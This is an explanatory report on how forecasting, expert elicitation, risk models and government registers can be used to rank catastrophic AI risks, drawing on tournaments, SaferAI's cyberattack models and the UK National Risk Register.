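In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that had used the model. They set the weights using some of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and narrowness. But the performance-weighted answers were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, and scored higher because their ranges were much narrower. A team worried about false confidence might therefore reasonably prefer equal weights.

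In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts research a question and answer it privately, compare and discuss their answers, and then answer privately again. The facilitator averages the second answers, either equally or with weights based on each expert's performance on test questions. Unlike a traditional Delphi panel, the protocol lets experts question each other directly, which helps when they have understood the question differently.

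Weighting doesn't always help. Giving more weight to the UK analysts whose answers were more coherent produced slightly worse results than a plain average. A team with no good test questions loses little by weighting everyone equally.

### The dispute over a classified prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. US intelligence agencies ran one on a classified network that only government analysts could use. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner reported that its forecasts were on average 11.4 percentage points closer to the outcome than those in ordinary intelligence reports on the same questions.

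The reports mostly lacked numerical forecasts, so five analysts read them and estimated the probability that each one implied. Each analyst had written down their own forecast before reading a report. A later reanalysis found a strong correlation (0.52) between these forecasts and the estimates, so the study may have partly compared the market with the five analysts' own opinions.

The five readers, working alone, also made more accurate forecasts of their own than the ones they attributed to the reports, with average Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.252. The accuracy of their own forecasts did not differ significantly from the market's. The market's users had other advantages over the reports' authors, because they chose which questions to answer, could update their forecasts and got feedback on their accuracy.

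The market may still be better than the reports, but this study can't show it. A fairer test would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, and have everyone answer in numbers. fp21 concludes that markets generally perform about as well as other ways of combining human forecasts. In one experiment, markets did better early in short questions, and teams did better on longer ones.

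### A tournament about human extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters gave AI 2.1% and nuclear war 4%, while experts in each field gave AI 12% and nuclear war 8%. The two groups therefore ranked these dangers in opposite orders. Most of the disagreement remained after months of argument, and the same happened in the smaller debate between sceptics and worried experts the following year.

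Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
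| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes aren't independent, because faster AI progress in general would produce all of them. Multiplying the ratios between the columns, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, therefore overstates the evidence. Its weight is probably closer to that of a single question, which favours the experts by between two and four to one.

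Even that supports the experts only on the speed of AI progress. Someone can expect rapid progress and still doubt that it will lead to catastrophe, as the sceptics in the 2023 debate did. The experts' lead also disappears across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered energy and weapons. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median was slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but not more accurate than the trend rule.

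### Forecasts of AI since 2025

The newest expert panel has also found AI progress hard to forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That would be consistent with the forecast, but few people had expected a solution so soon.

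Todd compared many such forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Experts also underestimated the speed of change, but by less. However, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

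Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. A forecast of three hours by December can turn out too low in April, but it can't turn out too high until December. Still, this can't explain all the errors, which are too large and too common. A team should therefore be wary of low probabilities that depend on AI lacking some ability for several more years.

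### AI systems as forecasters

A team can now also ask AI systems for forecasts. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in a 2023 study GPT-4 did not significantly beat a forecaster who always said 50%, but that in a later experiment twelve models together matched a crowd of 925 people.

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as skilled humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters. An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on a popular forecasting website, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

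Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. But Metaculus gets a similar result in contests with current human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

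Those contests also show a limit to averaging. The ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but it can't make up for a majority of weak forecasters. A team should choose its members by their record before averaging their forecasts.

AI forecasters make it cheap to put hundreds of questions to a good forecaster, which used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they underestimate AI progress just as humans do, a weakness that matters for ranking threats. In the summer of 2026, AI and human forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, so averaging their forecasts would not have corrected the error.

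The other weakness is conditional questions, such as how likely an attack would be if DNA suppliers screened every order. A team needs answers like these to decide where to spend its money. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers are working on a new test.

### Why a good record says little about a 0.1% event

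A forecaster can have an excellent record on one-year questions and still be wrong by a factor of ten about a catastrophe. Suppose one person puts the chance of some disaster this year at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Metaculus compares two forecasters by taking 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If there is no disaster, the second person scores 0.9 points lower than the first. Averaged over 99 questions, the difference is less than 0.01 points, while the margin of error on the average in the *FutureEval Spring Results* was about 3.6 points either way.

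More questions of the same kind would help, but nobody has enough independent questions about AI catastrophes. About 330 would have to resolve without a disaster before the record favoured a probability of 0.1% over one of 1% by 20 to 1.

One-year questions may even favor a habit that would make forecasters miss an unprecedented disaster. The world usually changes slowly, so people who expect little change tend to score well. This doesn't mean the pessimists are right, because expecting little change will usually be correct about disasters too.

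In the tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. All the participants were experts or proven forecasters and only 38 questions had resolved, so the analysis could have missed a weak connection. Still, the team can't settle a dispute about extinction by checking who was more accurate on last year's questions.

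Even in a very large forecasting record, good calibration on average can hide poor calibration where mistakes do the most harm. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

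### Using questions that resolve soon

Forecasting is more useful for the early steps of a threat scenario, because these can happen within a year or two and the team can then score its forecasts. In proposals RAND published in 2026, Stebbins and colleagues suggest that analysts add precise forecasting questions and numerical probabilities to methods they already use, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis.

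Researchers at RAND and Metaculus have developed a fuller procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. A team writes its scenarios, identifies the forces that would drive each one, and lists signals that would show those forces at work. It then turns the signals into questions, each with a deadline and a clear test for the answer, and has forecasters answer them. When a question resolves unexpectedly, the team revises the scenario.

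The procedure favours questions with a high value of information, meaning that their answers could change a decision. Suppose an attack on a payment system has a 3% chance and an equally harmful attack on a power grid has a 4% chance. The team considers two questions about payment systems:

- Will an AI agent break into a well-defended copy of a bank's network in a public test by the end of next year? The team gives this a 25% chance. A yes would raise the probability of the attack to 6%, and a no would lower it to 2%.
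- Will banks report more AI-written phishing emails next year? The team gives this a 50% chance. A yes would raise the probability of the attack to 3.2%, and a no would lower it to 2.8%.

The question about the bank network test is the better one to forecast, because a yes would move the payment system ahead of the power grid in the ranking. Neither answer to the phishing question could change the ranking, so the team shouldn't spend money on forecasting it.

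The researchers call their approach exploratory, and its obvious weakness is that nobody can score the 6% and the 2%, which are judgements about a rare event. Forecasters can be scored only on whether the agent breaks into the network. The team can still check that the two figures are coherent, because their average, weighted by the chances that the agent does or does not break in, should equal the current estimate. Here 0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 2% = 3%, which matches it.

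## Modelling how a threat would unfold

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a disaster directly, or they can estimate each step that leads to it. The second approach produces a risk model, which sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. Engineers have modelled nuclear accidents this way since the 1970s, and researchers have recently begun to model AI-aided cyberattacks. A risk model is useful for finding the step that matters most, but there is much less evidence that the model's final estimate is accurate enough to rank catastrophes.

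### A chain of four steps

Suppose a team wants to know the chance that, within ten years, a criminal group uses AI to shut down a country's hospital computers. The team estimates the probability of each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Estimate | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A group decides to attack the hospitals | 60% | Police records of past attacks |
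| It gets a capable AI model without working safeguards | 50% | Tests of how easily safeguards fail |
| It breaks into the hospital network | 20% | Trials on a copy of the network |
| It shuts the computers down before defenders stop it | 50% | Expert judgement |

Multiplying the four estimates gives 3%. If an equally harmful attack on the power grid has a 4% chance, the grid ranks first.

Modest errors at each step can change that order. If the true probability of each of the four steps is 1.25 times the team's estimate, the chance of the hospital attack is 2.4 times as high (1.25⁴), or 7.3%. If each is lower by the same factor, the chance is 1.2%. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but someone who overrates AI will probably overrate it at every step.

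The number of steps also affects the estimate. Suppose the team splits the last step into three smaller ones and cautiously gives each a 70% chance. The chance that all three happen is 34% instead of 50%, and the total falls to 2.1%. Adding alternative routes to the disaster raises the total. A team can check for both problems by asking a second group to estimate the whole scenario directly.

### Fault trees and event trees

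A fault tree can calculate the chance of a disaster as well as list its causes. Its branches meet at "gates". At an AND gate, every cause has to occur, so the team multiplies the probabilities. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and the formula for two independent causes is

*P*(A or B) = *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A)*P*(B).

Suppose attackers can enter the hospital network with a stolen password or through an unknown software flaw. The password route works only if they steal a password (40%) and a second login check fails (30%), which gives 12%. The software route has a 9% chance of working. The chance that at least one route works is 12% + 9% − 1% (the chance that both work), or 20%, the figure in the table.

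An event tree starts from a first event and branches forwards at each success or failure. In a hypothetical example, defenders have a 50% chance of stopping an attack after a break-in, before it causes any loss. If they fail, there is an 80% chance that backups limit the loss to $5 billion and a 20% chance that the backups also fail and the loss is $200 billion. The expected loss from a break-in is 0.4 × $5 billion + 0.1 × $200 billion, or $22 billion, and $20 billion of that comes from the least likely branch. A team that plotted only the typical outcome on a risk matrix would miss that branch.

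*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both trees to a 1975 US study of reactor safety. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the approach spread after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that older methods had struggled to predict. Nuclear engineers now model thousands of scenarios, using failure records, component tests and expert judgement. They also design plants conservatively against a limited set of accidents, without relying on probabilities.

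### When one step depends on another

In the hospital chain, a single cause could make several steps easier. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the attackers' AI is very good at hacking. If it is, they have a 50% chance of breaking in and an 80% chance of beating the defenders. If it isn't, the chances are 10% and 40%.

Averaged over both cases, the chances of the break-in and the last step succeeding are 20% and 50%, as in the table. But the chance of both succeeding is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 13%, instead of the 10% from multiplying the averages. A successful break-in is evidence that the AI is good, so the chance for the last step should have been 65%. This raises the chance of the whole attack from 3% to 3.9%, close to that of the power grid scenario.

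A Bayesian network is a diagram for calculations like this one. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly affect it. The team can update the network as it learns more. For example, if tests show that the attackers' AI is very good, the chance of the hospital attack jumps to 12%. But the tables grow quickly, and a step that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers responding to defenders who are responding to them.

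### Carrying the uncertainty through

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the team gives each step a range instead of a single number. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the overall estimate is.

Suppose the team is 90% sure that each of its original four estimates is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. If the errors are independent, about 90% of the results fall between 1.9% and 4.7%, and the hospital attack ranks above the power grid in about one run in seven. If the errors all go in the same direction, the range widens to between 1.2% and 7.3%, and the hospital attack ranks first in about three runs in ten. A team that simulates only independent errors may therefore be overconfident in its ranking, so it should run the simulation both ways.

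The team can then vary one step at a time to find which step's uncertainty affects the result most. If experts' estimates for the break-in range from 5% to 60%, the total ranges from 0.75% to 9%, and the team should look for better evidence on break-ins before it refines anything else. The best step to defend may be a different step, the one that is cheapest to halve, because halving the probability of any step halves the total.

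### Does splitting an estimate make it more accurate?

Splitting a question into parts helps mostly with quantities that people find very hard to guess. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to answer either whole questions or the same questions split into parts. People answered more accurately when the questions were split, especially on subjects they knew little about.

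MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting a question into parts can also make answers less accurate. They asked 280 people ten questions with known answers and measured errors as ratios, so an answer of half or twice the true number has an error of 2. The table shows five of the questions.

| Question | True answer | Error, whole question | Error, in parts |
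|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting a question into parts reduced the error on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, though the improvement was statistically significant on only three. It increased the error on three of the four questions with small answers. The worst case was the question about Argentine immigrants, where the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. One part was the population of the United States, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two.

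The chance of an AI catastrophe is extreme and uncertain, which is a reason to break the estimate into parts. But MacGregor and Armstrong tested large quantities, not small probabilities, and found that this works only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. With AI threats, the parts may not be easier. An expert who can't say how likely the hospital attack is may know just as little about whether an AI-aided group would beat the hospital's defenders.

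Splitting also does little to make people's ranges more realistic. MacGregor and Armstrong found that people were only slightly less overconfident when they estimated a problem in parts. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, advanced programming students estimated how long projects would take them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of their estimates, and splitting the projects into subtasks made no difference. If the ranges that go into a Monte Carlo simulation are this narrow, its output range will be too narrow as well.

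### Nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks

The most detailed AI risk models so far come from the research organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

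For each kind of attack, they calculate the expected loss per year as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If 50 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $300,000, the expected loss is $3 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 30%, the loss nearly triples to $8.6 million. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. They first used past incidents and expert review to estimate the losses without AI, then estimated the losses with AI.

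With the best AI of late 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine models, and most for phishing. None of the four factors was the main cause in every model, so a defence that reduces only one, such as the number of attackers, would leave much of the added risk. Estimated losses were much higher still when the researchers modelled an AI that could solve every task in the tests they used.

### From a test score to a probability of harm

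The researchers based their estimates on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts how likely attackers would be to succeed at a given step if they used an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range.

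Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small firms. They followed the IDEA protocol, with a discussion between two rounds of private answers. Each expert had to give up to 50 estimates for that model alone, so for the other eight models the researchers used an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. A human expert then checked the AI's answers for implausible values.

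Little evidence supports estimating harm from benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data link a score to a change in real-world risk. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked experts about only one step of a six-step attack. The benchmarks also don't test the ability to deceive people, so the large increase estimated for phishing depends on using an AI's skill at hacking puzzles to guess how well it could write a convincing email.

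The simulated experts are another weak point. On the ransomware model, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these numbers, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less.

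In two models, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or slow down attackers, but the researchers suspect that part of the fall came from how the experts gave their ranges. The formula for the mean of a quantity is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the best guess and *b* the highest. If the range without AI is 1 to 30 with a best guess of 2, the mean is 6.5. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to 1 to 6, the mean drops to 2.5, which cuts the estimated risk by more than half. A team can catch this error by comparing the best guesses as well as the means.

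Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help set priorities. That would be reasonable if the errors were similar in every model, because the order of priorities would then stay the same. But the researchers compared human and simulated experts on only one of the nine models, so nobody knows whether the errors are similar.

### Wide coverage or detailed chains

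A team that models a few attacks in detail can miss other dangers. In the approach of *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), assessors instead work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system's features and backwards from possible harms. A suggested formula for likelihood has three parts:

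*P*(harm) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse, if it exists) × *P*(harm, if misused).

Multiplying 50%, 10% and 2% gives 0.1%. The assessors place each result in a wide band instead of reporting an exact number. This better reflects what they know, but it brings back a problem with risk matrices, because two scenarios in the same band can differ severalfold.

The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with one that uses a Bayesian network to decide whether a threat has crossed a set limit. Their team includes developers of both methods.

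| | SaferAI's scenario models | Bayesian network for limits |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | The steps of particular attacks | Causes across the whole system, including defences |
| Main result | Expected loss per year | Chance that risk exceeds a limit |
| Best use | Finding which step to block | Deciding when to require an audit or a pause |

The difference is smaller than one might expect from the names, because SaferAI also stores its attack chains as Bayesian networks. Expected loss is more useful for ranking than a limit, because all losses above a limit count the same, as they do in the open-ended top band of a risk matrix.

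The workshop left most of the hard questions open, including which kind of model suits which threat and how to combine test results, past incidents and expert judgement. Most current models treat their estimates as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But ten estimates form 45 pairs that might be related, so modelling every connection may add more guesses than it removes. Participants also doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when data are scarce, since it can make a model look more accurate than it is.

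Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models and comparing them. If the models disagree about the size of a loss but agree on which defence would help most, that agreement is useful. It is much less useful if the same experts or the same AI system supplied the numbers for every model.

### Missing routes and attackers who adapt

People overlook missing branches in a fault tree, and they overlook missing routes in a risk model too. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk, but think this can be good enough for setting priorities. That is true only if the models are about equally incomplete. If a team has modelled nine routes to a cyberattack and one route to losing control of an AI system, the cyberattack will look more likely partly because the team has studied it more. ACH, by contrast, tends to favour the threats with the least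 evidence. To check whether uneven modelling has affected the ranking, the team can count the routes behind each total and see whether the scenarios with the most routes rank highest.

Human attackers also respond to defences, unlike a faulty valve in a power station. Suppose the stolen password gets a group into the hospital network 12% of the time and the software flaw 9% of the time, and the group will try only the better route. If the hospitals improve their login checks and cut the password's success rate to 2%, the attackers switch to the flaw, so their chance of getting in falls only to 9%. SaferAI's models can represent a choice between routes, but they leave out new defences because SaferAI thinks attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

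The best argument for using numbers despite these faults is that people can check and correct them. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses barely change, the model was wrong, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This argument is strong for common cybercrime, which causes losses every year, but weaker for catastrophes, which have no such record.

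Researchers can still test some of the steps. For example, they can randomly give some novice hackers access to an AI system and measure how much better they do than novices without it. If the team assumed that AI doubles the chance of a break-in but the trial shows an increase of only a fifth, they can correct that step and recalculate the total. Workshop participants also recommended recording the assumption behind every number and updating the model when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable AI.

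### Asking insurers to price an AI disaster

Insurers may be able to supply better estimates of the harm. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the US government copy an exercise it already runs for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and most insurers that sell the relevant cover must estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and use malware against a large cloud provider at about the same time. Estimates for an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, totalled more than $240 billion.

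The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and more than 700 insurers seem to have taken part in 2017. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters, which would make it harder to price. But they argue that many of the losses would be kinds that insurers already have to estimate, such as those from a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

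They also argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. The terrorism exercise can't do that, because the insurers estimate the loss an attack would cause but not its probability. The earlier *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write the scenarios and underwriters independently estimate both the probability and the loss. Separating the two jobs makes sense, since people who have written a vivid story may find it too convincing.

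Insurers have no special knowledge of how likely an AI catastrophe is. EconoFact reports that they often lack confidence in covering large AI losses because they don't have reliable data on past incidents. A team could therefore get loss estimates from insurers and probabilities from forecasters and risk models. Good loss estimates can settle some comparisons even when the probabilities are rough. If one disaster would cost $240 billion and another $20 billion, the first has the higher expected loss unless the second is at least twelve times as likely.

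## How governments and AI developers set priorities now

The UK government ranks national dangers on a likelihood-impact matrix, but it treats AI mainly as a long-term pressure and assesses it separately. AI developers choose a few dangers to track and set capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Neither approach ranks AI catastrophes by expected loss, and both are hard to apply to accidents caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

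### How the UK register works

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, or 95 entries in all. Officials assess each entry in four steps:

1. They describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of the risk that they still judge plausible.
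2. They estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in a set period, and place it in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or above 25%.
3. They score the harm in seven dimensions, which are human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the overall score, from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).
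4. Experts from industry, charities, universities, local bodies and government challenge the result.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that officials estimate the likelihood of an attack by judging the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combining the three judgements into one percentage. They use this method because counting past attacks isn't enough.

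The register gives each risk its own small matrix, where lines extending from the dot give some idea of how uncertain the scores are. Muncaster (2026), in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, reports that the new entry for a nationwide digital outage has a likelihood anywhere from 1% to above 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic, so it could belong in any of nine of the 25 cells. The main matrix omits these ranges and shows the outage as a number in one cell.

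Verbal labels for likelihood are less reliable than the numbers. Officials call a 5–25% chance of a pandemic "high" in the guide, but in Muncaster's account of the register, the same range is labelled "highly unlikely". Both labels make some sense, since 5–25% is high for a national disaster and low for an everyday event, but a reader who sees only the labels could rank two equally likely risks far apart.

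### Two years for attacks, five for accidents

Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all other risks over five. This is sensible because malicious threats can change much more quickly. But officials plot both kinds on the same likelihood axis, which the Cabinet Office said would allow "like-for-like comparison".

If the chance of an attack stays the same from year to year, its probability over five years is

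*P*₅ = 1 − (1 − *P*₂)^2.5,

where *P*₂ is its probability over two years. The exponent is 2.5 because five years contain two and a half two-year periods.

| Chance over two years | Chance over five years | Band on the register | Band over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 1–5% | 1–5% |
| 4% | 9.7% | 1–5% | 5–25% |
| 8% | 18.8% | 5–25% | 5–25% |
| 12% | 27.4% | 5–25% | Above 25% |

Any attack with a two-year chance of about 2% to 5%, or about 11% to 25%, is one band too low compared with floods and accidents.

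Comparing likelihoods over different periods can reverse a ranking. Suppose a cyberattack has a 4% chance over two years and an equally harmful flood has an 8% chance over five. The flood would be one band higher on the register. At the same rate over five years, the attack would have a 9.7% chance and should rank first.

The register gives a failure of water infrastructure and a cyberattack on it the same likelihood, 5–25%, but over five years for the failure and two for the attack. At a constant rate, the attack would have a 12–51% chance of happening within five years, so the two aren't equally likely. The attack doesn't necessarily belong above the failure, though, because the register rates the failure as more harmful.

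Assuming a constant rate may understate the risk of AI-aided attacks. If the yearly chance doubles each year, a 4% chance over the first two years becomes 36% over five, which is two bands higher. *Cyber chief* (2026), a warning from the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, says the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Officials can make the estimates comparable by converting the five-year probabilities to two years. The government could reasonably object to extending the two-year estimates, because nobody can forecast attackers' behaviour five years ahead. But floods and equipment failures happen at fairly steady rates, so an 8% chance over five years is about 3.3% over two, which can be compared with the two-year estimate of 4%. Any team that takes probabilities from several sources should write the period next to each one and convert them all to the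 same period before ranking anything.

### AI as a chronic risk

The government divides risks into acute ones, such as a fire or a terrorist attack, and chronic ones, which do damage gradually over many years. It counts AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and uses a different method to assess chronic risks.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks, uses that method. It describes probabilistic assessment as less effective for lasting, system-wide problems. Officials gathered evidence, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks affect one another. The AI entry discusses biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation and an AI arms race, and links AI to cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons.

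This is a reasonable way to find scenarios. The analysis suggests that organisations pick several chronic risks at random, write short stories about how they might combine, and trace the consequences over 20 years or more. But nobody can rank the results against a pandemic, because the entries have no probabilities or harm scores.

AI can still affect the matrix indirectly, but only through dangers that already have an acute entry. Departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, so if AI doubles the chance of a cyberattack on a water company, the department responsible can raise its estimate.

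Losing control of an AI system may be such a danger. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*. He did not say that the register would include them, but pointed to the chronic risks analysis and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include loss of control. So part of the government has assessed the danger, but the answer doesn't show how likely or harmful officials think it is, or where it would rank beside a pandemic or a power cut.

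### The case for leaving AI off the matrix

The best argument for the government's approach is that the register is for planning responses. The Cabinet Office describes it as a "cause-agnostic" basis for dealing with consequences that many risks share. During a power cut, a hospital needs a generator whether the cause was a storm, a foreign state or an AI agent. On this view, adding an AI version of every disaster would lengthen the register without changing the preparations.

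Officials have applied this reasoning when choosing entries. In an internal guide later published by the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government told departments to avoid listing several scenarios with very similar consequences. A risk could be left out if a more likely one would do much the same harm, or if there was too little evidence to assess it. Under those rules, an AI-aided pandemic could be left out as a duplicate of a natural one, and loss of control over AI for lack of evidence.

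Leaving out scenarios that duplicate another's consequences is sound when planning stockpiles and hospital beds, but not when planning prevention. Vaccines help whether or not a pandemic is deliberate, while safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA help mainly against deliberate ones. A team that merges the two scenarios can't see how much those safeguards and checks would help. It should therefore keep scenarios separate when they need different preventive measures, even if their consequences are identical.

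The response may differ too. In October 2026 the UK government announced that its cyber security agency and its AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments are designed to handle, and would require new expertise. If so, a general plan for power cuts or cyberattacks won't be enough.

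The government also said it would look at ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses, and at using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services against loss of control. It had not settled the details of either.

A risk's place on the matrix affects how the government prepares for it. After the pandemic, the UK government (2025) gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in preparing for every risk with a catastrophic impact rating, and began writing a plan for each one, including who makes decisions and what triggers the plan. It had drafted all of these plans by the time it responded to the inquiry's second report. A catastrophic risk gets a plan whatever its rank among the others, but a risk with no rating is left out of this process. AI agents have no rating, so preparations for the risks they pose have had to come about in another way.

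### What went wrong with single worst cases

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes how a government can rank the right danger first and still prepare badly. From 2005 until the pandemic, official assessments consistently named pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk. A briefing for the health secretary who took office in July 2018 estimated its chance at 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and gave a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths.

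The assessments had only one other worst case for new human infectious diseases. Officials had based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03.

| Assessment | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

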